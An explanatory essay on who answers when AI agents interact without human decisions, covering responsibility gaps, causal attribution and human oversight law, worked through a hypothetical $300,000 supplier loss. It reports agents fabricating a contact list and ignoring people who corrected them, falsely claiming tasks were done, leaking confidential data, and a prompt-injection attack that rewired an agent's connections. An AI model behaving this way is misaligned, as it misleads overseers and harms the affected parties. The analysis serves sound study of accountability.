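# Who answers when AI agents deal with each other and no human decides

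## What it takes for someone to answer for a decision

An AI agent is a software system that uses an AI model to pursue a task in a loop. It plans a step, carries it out through a tool such as a database query or a payment service, observes the result and plans again, without a person approving each step. Companies use agents to buy goods, set prices, screen suppliers and publish text. An agent's principal is the person or organization it acts for. Its deployer, very often also the principal, is the company that puts it to work and sets its task and permissions. Its developer is the company that built the model or the agent.

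Accountability means, roughly, that someone who has done something must explain it to somebody who can judge the explanation and act on that judgement. Courts, auditors and parliaments work this way, and they usually start from a person who decided. When AI agents deal with each other, a decision can cost somebody a great deal of money even though no person made it or saw it. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue that ordinary fault-finding assumes human actors, decisions that follow one another in sequence, and causes that an outsider can read, and that AI agents violate all of these assumptions at once.

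### How agents reach one another

The simplest route is delegation. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial report that no single agent in a group could produce. Agent A hands the data collection to Agent B, which searches for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and net income from the filings, Agent D runs code on the figures to find trends, and Agent A writes up the result. Shared standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol, let agents find tools and each other. The agents can belong to different companies, and Tomašev and colleagues foresee markets in which an agent buys a skill it lacks.

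In a negotiation, agents whose principals want different things exchange offers and counteroffers, and may agree on a contract. Other contacts are looser. An agent posts a message in a shared space, and agents that nobody had in mind read it and act on it. Or a shop's pricing agent reads a competitor's price off a website and changes its own, and the competitor's agent reacts, though the two have never exchanged a message. The looser the contact, the less evidence there is afterwards. When two prices move together, the prices may be the only evidence, whereas a delegated task has a sender and an addressee.

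Suppose a retailer delegates its supplier reviews to a buying agent. The buying agent asks a sourcing firm's agent about one supplier, and the sourcing firm's agent asks a credit-data firm's agent. The answers come back along the same path, and the buying agent drops the supplier. The supplier, which was sound, loses $300,000. Nobody at any of the three companies saw the decision, and each agent may well have acted sensibly on the information it received.

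### The parts of accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability narrowly so that he can check whether European Union bodies are accountable to anyone. He treats it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

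Each part excludes something that people often mistake for accountability, such as publishing information. Suppose the credit-data firm put every answer its agent had given on a public website. The supplier could look itself up, but nobody would owe it an explanation. Bovens writes that open records help a forum but do not amount to scrutiny by one.

Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition. Bovens includes them, arguing that the possibility of a sanction, even one never imposed, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He uses the word "consequences" because "sanctions" sounds too legal, and he counts both a minister's resignation and a ruined reputation as consequences. The body that asks the questions need not be the one that acts on the answers. Many ombudsmen, for example, can expose a failing but must leave parliament to apply pressure.

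For someone who has lost money, the consequences matter most. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) takes four remedies from work on public services that also apply easily to the supplier: correcting the error (the retailer restores the account), punishing whoever was responsible, paying compensation, and changing the process to prevent a repeat. A forum may be able to order some of these but not others.

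### What the human decision-maker supplied

A purchasing manager in the buying agent's place who read a credit report and dropped the supplier would meet every requirement in Bovens's scheme. She has a name, so the forum knows whom to summon. She had a reason for her decision, and she knew or should have known what losing the account would do to the supplier. Someone can question her and compare her answers with her emails, and she can lose her job. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes the underlying model as a line from intention to conscious decision to act to consequence, which an investigator can trace back to a single deliberating person. Because one person met all the requirements, people had little reason to ask what each one contributed.

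When agents take her place, the parts are no longer all found in one person. The retailer still has a name and a bank account, so there is someone to sue, but nobody there intended to drop this supplier. Whoever configured the buying agent could foresee that it would sometimes drop a sound supplier, but not which one or when. Questioning is also harder, because an agent can explain its decision fluently, but the model generates that explanation when asked, and it may not describe what led to the decision.

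Some researchers would give the agents themselves a role in accountability. Cranefield and Oren want software agents that can give an account of their actions, demand one from other agents and change their behaviour in response. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) goes further and suggests ways for third parties and the state to hold an AI system itself accountable, or an associated entity such as its owner. An agent that kept a good account of its own actions would help with the questioning, but it could pay the $300,000 only if somebody had given it the money.

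The word "autonomous" can obscure who answers for a decision. Medsker and Virmani separate the engineer's sense, a system that runs without a prompt at every step, from Kant's, a rational being that gives itself moral law. They argue that no current AI system is autonomous in Kant's sense, and that when a company blames a failure on its system's autonomy, it draws attention away from the decisions people made in defining the system's permissions, designing its training and authorising its deployment. So if the retailer explains the supplier's loss by saying "the agent decided", an inquiry still has to ask who at the retailer gave a program the power to end a contract.

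### Many hands

Organisations had this problem long before AI. The political scientist Dennis Thompson named it the problem of many hands in 1980. So many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for it. Bovens writes that an outsider who looks into a large organisation finds "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

Even a group of three can make a decision that none of its members wanted. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, reports a case about an employee-owned firm where a committee of three must decide whether to cut pay to fund safety equipment. The cut goes ahead only if a majority votes yes on each of three separate issues. Each member votes no on a different issue and yes on the other two, so every issue passes two to one and the pay cut goes through, although all three members would have opposed it. Each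 can point to a consistent voting record, but the employees still have their pay cut. Three AI agents could produce the same kind of result even if each answered its own narrow question properly.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) recounts that she put it first among four barriers to accountability. The others were treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and owning software without being liable for it.

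Bovens lists four ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible. It can hold the organisation itself to account rather than individuals. It can have the head of the organisation answer for everyone. It can pick any member to answer for the whole organisation, which he finds hard to reconcile with modern ideas of guilt. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution, which is morally the most satisfactory option but requires the most evidence.

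These routes soon fall short in the supplier's case. A court can summon each of the three companies, so the corporate route works for each one separately, but nobody is in charge of all three. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that systems of agents have no equivalent of the chain of command that settles who bears ultimate responsibility in a human organisation. An agent that hands out work has nominal authority but sees little of how the other agent reached its answer, while the agent doing the work lacks the wider context. The credit-data firm's agent may have had no way of telling that a contract depended on its reply. The three companies are also not the only parties involved. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) observes that when agents trigger one another, responsibility spreads across owners, users and the designers of the systems.

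### The responsibility gap and its critics

In the problem of many hands, too many people could be responsible. *The responsibility gap*, published by Andreas Matthias in 2004, raises a different worry, that no one might be. It starts from the principle that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they know about and control. For ordinary machines, this means that the operator answers for the result if the machine works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer answers if it doesn't. The manufacturer's handover of control to the operator is marked by the operating manual. For example, someone who burns the house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible.

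This rule is hard to apply to machines that keep learning while in use. Matthias imagines an office lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in its building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The lift was not defective, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. The manufacturer could not have predicted this one, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Software agents also act outside their creator's "observation horizon", as he puts it, so the creator may hear of a fault only much later. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible. The problem also matters for agents that do not learn in use. What the retailer's buying agent does depends on what other companies'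 agents send it, and the retailer controls none of those agents.

The best-known sceptical reply comes from Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, though she cannot predict its behaviour. It injures bystanders. She is surely to blame, and the vehicle's autonomy does not excuse her. A responsibility gap can therefore open only where everyone took due care, and those who believe in gaps have yet to say exactly when a machine's autonomy makes people blameless in such cases. Gaps would not reward carelessness either, because careless people could still be blamed, punished and made to pay damages. Königs adds that it may be just to make people compensate for harm they caused even if they do not deserve blame for it, as some rules in liability law do.

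*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) offers a formal proof that single-person accountability fails under certain conditions. It summarises the sceptics' position as the view that existing institutions can absorb whatever uncertainty remains. Königs claims less than this. He leaves open whether gaps exist, and he sets aside the problem of many hands by stipulating that one engineer designs, builds and operates the vehicle alone, though he expects some of his findings to carry over to cases involving more people.

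His argument helps the supplier by giving an investigator specific questions to answer, such as whether the retailer tested its agent before letting it end contracts and whether the credit-data firm checked its data. The answers will probably often show that somebody was careless. But the argument is incomplete, because the supplier still has to find out who, and the evidence is held by three companies that don't want to share it. If the supplier can't identify who was at fault, it is about as badly off as if nobody were.

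Da Silva discusses a scheme that distinguishes four responsibility gaps, which concern blame, people's ability to explain what happened, the reasons institutions owe the public, and the duty to prevent harm. He warns that filling one may leave another open. For example, the retailer could give the supplier a full explanation without compensating it. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes replacing it with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

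### The nearest human

In practice, when no one clearly answers for a decision, someone usually gets blamed before long. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, looked at accidents in highly automated systems and found that blame fell on the operator closest to the machine, who often had little control over it. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame and so protect the technology, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver.

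Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so they had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also left a recurring fault in the pipes unfixed for weeks. Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. Even the presidential commission, which found systemic problems, wrote that without human failures it would have been a minor incident.

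Elish opens with a newer case, the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. She later pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation, according to Reuters' *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). Her own conduct complicates the example. DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reported that federal investigators had named it as the main cause of the crash, and that she was accused of looking at her phone, which she denied. But a driver can be careless and still carry blame that belongs partly to the people who designed her job.

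Nissenbaum worried that people would blame the computer, but Elish shows them blaming the person most closely associated with it. In the supplier's case, that might be a junior buyer at the retailer who never saw the decision but whose name is on the agent's account.

### The questions an investigator must answer

*An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes a description of the work that also suggests an order for it: establish the facts, assign causes and responsibility, apply a standard to the conduct, and have the means to impose a sanction. For the supplier's $300,000 that becomes:

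1. What passed between the three agents, and which step turned a sound supplier into a dropped one?
2. Could any person have stopped it, with enough time and information to do so?
3. Which person or organisation stands behind each agent?
4. What records did the companies keep, and can an outsider rely on them?
5. How much of the outcome belongs to the retailer, how much to the sourcing firm and how much to the credit-data firm?
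6. Which of them, or which developer behind them, should the supplier hold liable?
7. Who has the money to pay, and who can stop the agents before they drop the next sound supplier?

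## Working out how the agents produced the outcome

The supplier that lost $300,000 knows only that its orders stopped. An investigator first has to find out which agent, and which step, stopped them. This work, usually called causal attribution, comes before any question of blame because it affects whom the supplier can sensibly pursue. If one agent made a plain error, the supplier can start with that agent's owner. But if the loss came from how three agents' answers combined, looking for a single faulty agent may lead to the wrong company paying.

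### Who can see the agents and who can stop them

How much an investigator can recover depends on who governed the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

| Setting | Who can see what | Who can stop what |
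|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent ("singular governance") | The organisation can log every agent and every message between them. | It can halt any agent, withdraw its permissions or shut down the whole system. |
| Several organisations share rules ("federated governance") | Each organisation sees its own agents. A platform operator, if there is one, can also watch what crosses the platform. | Each organisation can stop its own agents. The operator can suspend participants or pause trading if the rules allow it. Nobody can undo a deal alone once it binds another company. |
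| Nobody governs the whole ("open environments") | Each organisation sees its own agents and whatever others send them. It may not know whom it is dealing with. | Each organisation can stop its own agents or refuse to deal. Nobody has the authority to stop the rest. |

A company that runs all the agents itself can still lose track of them, because they act faster than its staff can review and the reasoning behind one decision may be spread across several agents' logs. But it can examine all of those logs without anyone's permission. Once a second company is involved, each company holds only its own records, and an investigator can combine them only if the companies agreed on a way to do so or someone compels them. In an open environment, the other side may be impossible to identify, so the investigator may only ever get one side's records.

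The supplier's case does not fit neatly into any of these settings. The retailer probably has a contract with the sourcing firm, and the sourcing firm has one with the credit-data firm, but the retailer may have no agreement with the credit-data firm. Each company can ask its direct partner for records, but none can demand records from the whole chain. It therefore makes sense to classify each link separately. Reid and colleagues also treat the available governance as depending mainly on which boundary a link crosses.

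### A customer who turns out to be an agent

Companies can also be wrong about whether they govern every agent involved. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built to deal with people may look as if one organisation governs all of it, when some of those people are using agents. Suppose a retailer sets up an agent to handle refunds, tests it on human customers and logs everything it does. If a customer then lets an AI browser handle a complaint, the log looks much as it did before, but the conversation now involves an agent that the retailer did not configure and cannot inspect or stop.

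Nothing forces the customer to disclose that they are using an agent. The retailer could offer a separate interface for agents, but an undeclared agent can still use the one meant for people. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs, increasingly fail to stop capable agents.

If the refund agent starts approving refunds it should have refused, the retailer will search its own logs for the faulty step. Because those logs look complete, it may well blame the agent's instructions. But customers' agents may have caused the approvals by trying one wording after another until something worked. An investigator could check whether unrelated customers used the same phrases or replied within seconds at any hour, though neither would prove that an agent was involved.

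A company's agents can end up negotiating with other agents without the company changing anything. Walmart uses agents from Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within fixed limits, and according to Reid and colleagues, humans still negotiate for the suppliers. If a supplier bought its own negotiating agent, Walmart would be in an agent-to-agent negotiation.

An agent's connections can change while it is running. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which security researchers at Zenity Labs fed malicious instructions to an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents. The instructions made the agent set up a new chat connection, and it then answered messages from a bot that the attacker controlled. The design documents for such a system would still describe the old connections, so an investigator has to find out which connections existed when the harm occurred.

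### Why the cause may stay unknown

Reid and colleagues give three reasons why an investigator may be unable to name the cause: the record is incomplete, the record is complete but the decisive step is hard to identify, or no decisive step exists.

The simplest problem is an incomplete record. The credit-data firm may have kept its agent's answer but not the data behind it, or the sourcing firm may have no way to match its request to that answer. Better logging would solve this, but an investigator can still misread two good logs if the firms use the same word differently. Suppose the credit-data firm's agent marks a company "inactive" when the company has filed no accounts recently, and the sourcing firm's agent takes "inactive" to mean that the company has stopped trading. Each log would show an agent handling the message correctly by its own firm's definitions.

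Suppose the investigator has a complete record, and it shows three mistakes. The credit-data firm's agent confused the supplier with a bankrupt company of a similar name, though it noted that the match was uncertain. The sourcing firm's agent left that note out of its summary. The retailer's agent then ended the contract without asking questions. The supplier would have kept its account if any one of these mistakes had been avoided, so asking whether the outcome would have changed without a given step picks out all three. To choose between them, the investigator needs to know what each agent was supposed to do, and the messages alone may not show that.

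Reid and colleagues also consider this a matter of better record-keeping, which seems too optimistic. One of their own examples comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on different companies' models share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, while four agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name instead of pointing out that there was no list. Agents that found the file then treated it as proof that the list existed. The four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it was not real.

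The sequence of events here is clear, but people could still disagree about which cause mattered most, and a longer log would not settle it. The trouble began with o3's invention, but Sonnet's file made it much harder to correct, and the other agents ignored the people who told them the truth.

An investigator could rerun the exchange with one step changed. But agents built on language models do not always respond the same way to the same input, so a single rerun proves little. The investigator would need many runs and working copies of all three agents, two of which belong to other companies. Some agents also change over time, so the agent tested may differ from the one that acted. The agents in *Agents of Chaos*, for example, could edit their own operating instructions.

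The last possibility is diffuse causation, where the harm arises from many individually reasonable actions and no single step is decisive. Suppose the supplier has a 2% chance of failing within a year, and the retailer's agent drops any supplier above 4%. To be cautious, each agent in the chain raises the estimate by half. The credit-data firm's agent reports 3%, the sourcing firm's agent reports 4.5%, and the retailer's agent gets 6.75% and drops the supplier. If any one of them had not raised the estimate, the result would have been 4.5%, and the supplier would still have lost the account. A limit of 7% would have prevented this, but a limit of 4% is not obviously unreasonable.

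Engineers know this pattern from other systems. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites work showing that accidents can arise from interactions among controllers even when every component works as designed, and concludes that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole. Reid and colleagues write that only the participating agents together can count as the cause of such a harm. This is true but does not help the supplier much. It is more useful to ask what people decided before the agents ran, including whether anyone at the three companies checked if the others were already adding a margin.

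### How often the interaction is to blame

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to count such failures. It covers seven popular frameworks for building groups of agents that work on a shared task. With help from six expert annotators, the researchers listed 14 ways these groups fail, then used a language model to label 1,642 recorded runs. The systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of tasks, but they used older models, and current ones probably do better.

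The 14 kinds of failure fall into three categories. About 44% of failures were problems with the design of the system, such as an agent not following the task specification. Roughly one in three were failures of coordination between agents, which Cemri and colleagues call inter-agent misalignment. An agent might drift from the task, withhold information another agent needed, or not ask for clarification. The rest were failures of checking, such as stopping too early or approving a wrong result.

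The one-in-three figure needs some care because the coordination category includes cases where an agent's action does not match its own stated reasoning, which could also happen with an agent working alone. Early mistakes by single agents also matter. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a chain of three agents that planned, carried out and criticised a piece of work. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors, so an investigator who has the whole chain should probably start at the beginning.

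Cemri and colleagues also note that groups of agents often perform only slightly better than a single agent. *ToMAS* (2026) summarises research in which the simpler system generally performs better when both have the same budget. So it is fair to ask a company why it divided a task among several agents, since a person made that choice and it created the handoffs where things could go wrong.

In these studies, the agents were on the same side and had one designer. The supplier's case is harder because each agent works for a different company and has information the others cannot see. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation in more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios, including legal work, security incidents and contract negotiations. Each agent had its own documents, tools and instructions, and could communicate with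 the others only by message.

No agent chose on its own to check another agent's factual claim against a source, though some repeated a calculation, and checks took place where the system required them. Agents also failed to act on contradictions they had found. For instance, a shopping agent noticed that a merchant's claim about restocking in 18 days conflicted with a warehouse record showing units available, but it gave up on the purchase anyway.

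The retailer's agent would therefore quite likely have accepted a wrong credit report without question. Asking another agent for a second opinion might not have helped either. Reid and colleagues cite research by Kim and colleagues on more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Shekkizhar and colleagues also show why a good result is poor evidence that the agents behaved well. The two sides in one dispute over a service failure agreed on a $24,000 settlement that passed all ten checks on the outcome, but the vendor's agent had revealed confidential information about the cause. Agents also reported documents as "not provided" when they had never asked the agents that held them. An outsider who reads such a report cannot tell a mistake from a lie without logs of what each agent did. The study relied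 heavily on automated labelling, with human checks on the labels that mattered most, and its findings cover which failures occur, not how often.

*Agents of Chaos* put agents in a less controlled setting. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to break six agents that had email accounts, persistent memory, the ability to run commands on their own machines and access to Discord, a chat service. Four agents shared one Discord server and two shared another. The study describes eleven cases of failure. When the agents dealt with each other, some got stuck in loops that used up computing resources, unsafe practices spread from one agent to another, and agents passed on defamatory claims. In an attack that failed, agents coordinated with each other about a suspicious request, so contact between agents was not always harmful.

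Several agents also reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise, which is another reason to distrust an agent's own account of its actions. The study is good evidence that these things can happen, but it gives little indication of how often they happen without human prompting, because people initiated most of the agents' actions and were often trying to cause trouble.

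None of this research shows how common such failures are in business. They may still be rare, because the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in 2026 rarely connected agents to each other on purpose. But two programs can cause trouble together even if nobody meant to connect them and neither uses AI.

### The $23.7 million book about flies

In 2011 a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new ones for more than $1.7 million each. Eisen watched the prices of the new copies for over a week and worked out the rules behind them, as he explains in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

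The effect of one round comes from multiplying the two numbers:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

Both prices therefore rose by about 26.8% per round. After *n* rounds, bordeebook's price was its starting price times 1.2684 to the power *n*. When the laboratory first saw the listings, profnath was asking $1,730,045.91, which puts bordeebook's price at about $2.2 million. The highest price, $23,698,655.93, was 10.78 times that. Since 1.2684 to the power 10 is 10.78, the peak came ten rounds after the first sighting.

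Nobody knows what the first price was. The sellers eventually reset their prices to $106.23 and $134.97. If they had started at those prices, it would have taken 51 rounds to reach $23.7 million, or about seven weeks at one round a day.

Neither rule alone would have caused the price spiral. If its rival had kept the price at $100, profnath's program would have set its own at $99.83 and left it there, and bordeebook's would have done the same at $127.06. Prices could spiral only because each program reacted to the other and the product of their two multipliers was greater than 1. No single step was decisive, because every round followed the same rules.

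Both sellers had sensible reasons for their rules. According to Eisen, profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. He guesses that bordeebook did not have the book and would have had to buy one if a customer ordered it, so it needed to charge well above profnath's price. Adding a markup to cover the cost of buying an item is ordinary business, so bordeebook does not deserve more of the blame just because its markup pushed the price up.

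Both owners were wrong to let a program set prices with no upper limit and then not look at the results. Either could have prevented the outcome with a rule that no used-book seller would find restrictive, such as "never ask more than $1,000 without checking with me". Amazon, which ran the marketplace, could also see both prices and could have questioned a textbook priced at more than a million dollars.

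So an outcome can involve carelessness even if no step was decisive. When the agents are people, US law calls similar carelessness "negligent supervision". Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that a principal may be liable if it fails to take reasonable care in monitoring or controlling those who act for it, and they extend the idea to AI agents. Nobody seems to have lost money over the book, so no court had to decide whether negligent supervision applied to a pricing program.

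The case was easier to solve than the supplier's would be. The prices were public, and the rules were so simple that Eisen could work them out by dividing one price by the other. An agent built on a language model has no fixed multiplier to find. The remedy was also simple, because a loop between two programs ends as soon as one stops responding to the other. On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's soon followed, falling to $134.97.

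## Checking whether a human supervisor was really in control

A rule such as "check with me before asking more than $1,000" would have stopped the book prices from climbing, if the person had time to look. Many laws and company policies likewise require a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve a system's action before it takes effect. When something goes wrong, that person appears to have made the decision.

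Suppose the retailer had such a rule, and its log shows that an employee approved dropping the supplier. Before anyone blames her, an investigator should find out whether she could realistically have refused.

### Time, information, authority and overruling

The supervisor's response time is the easiest thing to measure. The log usually records when the request reached her screen and when she answered it. If she answered after four seconds, she did not read a credit report. A long gap proves less, because she may have been doing something else.

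She also needed to know what her approval would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave them too little information. Prompts often show a command and not its effect, so a request to run a setup script looks routine even though approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The prompt "Set supplier 4471 to inactive" would be just as unhelpful if the change ended a contract.

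The problem is worse when the agents belong to different companies. If the sourcing firm's agent leaves out the credit-data firm's note that a match was uncertain, the retailer's reviewer can read everything on her screen and still not know about the uncertainty.

Authority means that the supervisor could refuse the action and, if necessary, stop the agent. A formal power to refuse gives her little control if her manager judges her by how many requests she clears. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends dropping such targets and choosing supervisors who gain nothing from an approval.

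The supervisor's record of overruling the agent is harder to interpret. If she almost never objects, she may have stopped paying attention, or the agent may be very good. An independent audit can help show which. Suppose she overruled 5 of 10,000 decisions, and an audit suggests that the agent got 1% wrong. Then about 100 bad decisions reached her, and she caught at most five.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for changes over time. It is a bad sign if reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or if a reviewer stops asking for more information when the stakes rise. They admit that this is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. A reviewer could, for example, wait thirty seconds before clicking "approve".

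### One reviewer and forty agents

An investigator can also check whether the job was possible at all. Suppose the retailer runs 40 agents that each make 30 decisions an hour, and a proper review takes two minutes. The number of reviewers it needs is:

decisions per hour × minutes per review ÷ 60 = (40 × 30) × 2 ÷ 60 = 40

At two minutes per decision, the retailer needs one reviewer for every agent, all working without a break. If a person can manage 45 minutes of careful review in an hour, it needs 54. A single reviewer working without a break can examine 30 of the 1,200 decisions made each hour, or 2.5%. If she has to approve all of them, she can either spend three seconds on each or spend two minutes on each and let the backlog grow by 1,170 decisions an hour. Reid and colleagues count oversight that saturates in this way among the failures that concern safety researchers.

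The supervisor took three seconds on average to approve a request, but she may have approved hundreds of stationery orders quickly and spent ten minutes on this supplier. The investigator therefore needs to know how long she spent on this decision. A three-second approval would be poor evidence that she decided anything. If she read the report, had the power to refuse and ignored an obvious warning, she deserves some of the blame.

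Otherwise, most of the blame belongs to whoever designed her job. That person could have done the same calculation before switching the agents on, so the overload was foreseeable. Blaming the reviewer would make her what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The retailer also can't convincingly cite human approval of every decision as evidence that it took care, because its own staffing made proper review impossible.

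British law on self-driving vehicles takes a similar view of control. Interface's policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) explains that the law moves liability away from the person in the vehicle while the vehicle drives itself, and that control can return to that person given adequate time or warning. The brief suggests that an agent's request for approval could likewise shift responsibility back to the user if the user is able to intervene, though three seconds would hardly be enough time to do so.

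### How people behave when agents ask for approval

More time helps only if people use it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

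One group of 34 people approved or refused every action, and they blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions. They spent an average of 142 seconds on the whole day, about eight seconds per decision.

For another group of 44, a model allowed eight actions by itself and passed ten to the person, including all seven unrequested ones. This group blocked 53.9%. Fewer interruptions did not make people stricter about the requests that remained.

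The last group, of 35 people, set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information). Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who were asked to approve each action, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about.

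Late in recruitment, Yan assigned all new participants to the group that set rules, so the comparison with that group is not fully random. Participants also did not have their own money or privacy at stake, and people may be more careful when they do. But participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so an investigator should probably give little weight to a reviewer's statement that she felt in charge.

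These sessions lasted about eleven minutes. Reviewing agents all day for months may be harder, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator has for when she must step in. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this now applies to AI agents. They cite research in which experienced programmers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

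They also fear a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success in training, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and the next version will produce more of them. Their position paper relies on research into other kinds of automation and on people's own reports, so a retailer cannot use it to predict how soon a reviewer of purchasing agents will stop noticing errors.

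*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic both told a US government consultation that users who get used to confirmation prompts start approving them without scrutiny. It also cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

The best-known critique of oversight rules, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021), predates most of these agents. Green surveyed 41 policies requiring human oversight and concluded that people cannot do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies let vendors and agencies avoid answering for the harm their algorithms cause. He proposed requiring agencies to first justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then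 have to review and approve that case before the agency could adopt the system.

Green was writing about governments. A retailer doesn't need a democratic vote to approve its software, but its board or insurer could ask for the same evidence. The difficulty also arises in the private sector. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green says that the people who check whether Google's software was right to ban a Gmail account have many cases and little time.

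### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret and override its output, and halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

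Article 14 covers the supervisor's information and authority, but it sets no minimum time per decision. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises Article 14's focus on providers, the Act's word for developers, because it doesn't adequately address how design and context cause automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much. A developer can warn the retailer about this bias, but the retailer chooses how many agents each employee supervises.

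The duty does not apply yet. High-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law firm Cooley dates its entry into force to 27 July 2026, less than a week before the deadline. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include some hiring and credit decisions.
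- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that this date was previously 2 August 2027.

Even then, Article 14 may not help the supplier. Annex III covers credit checks on individuals, not companies, and the stated purpose of the oversight is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A lost supply contract does not fit easily under any of these.

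### When a credit score counts as the decision

Data protection law already limits decisions made without a human. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

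The word "solely" gives companies a reason to place a human somewhere in the process, or to say that somebody else decided. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, took the second approach. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her its data on her and erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but it kept the details and their weighting secret and said its customers made the actual decisions.

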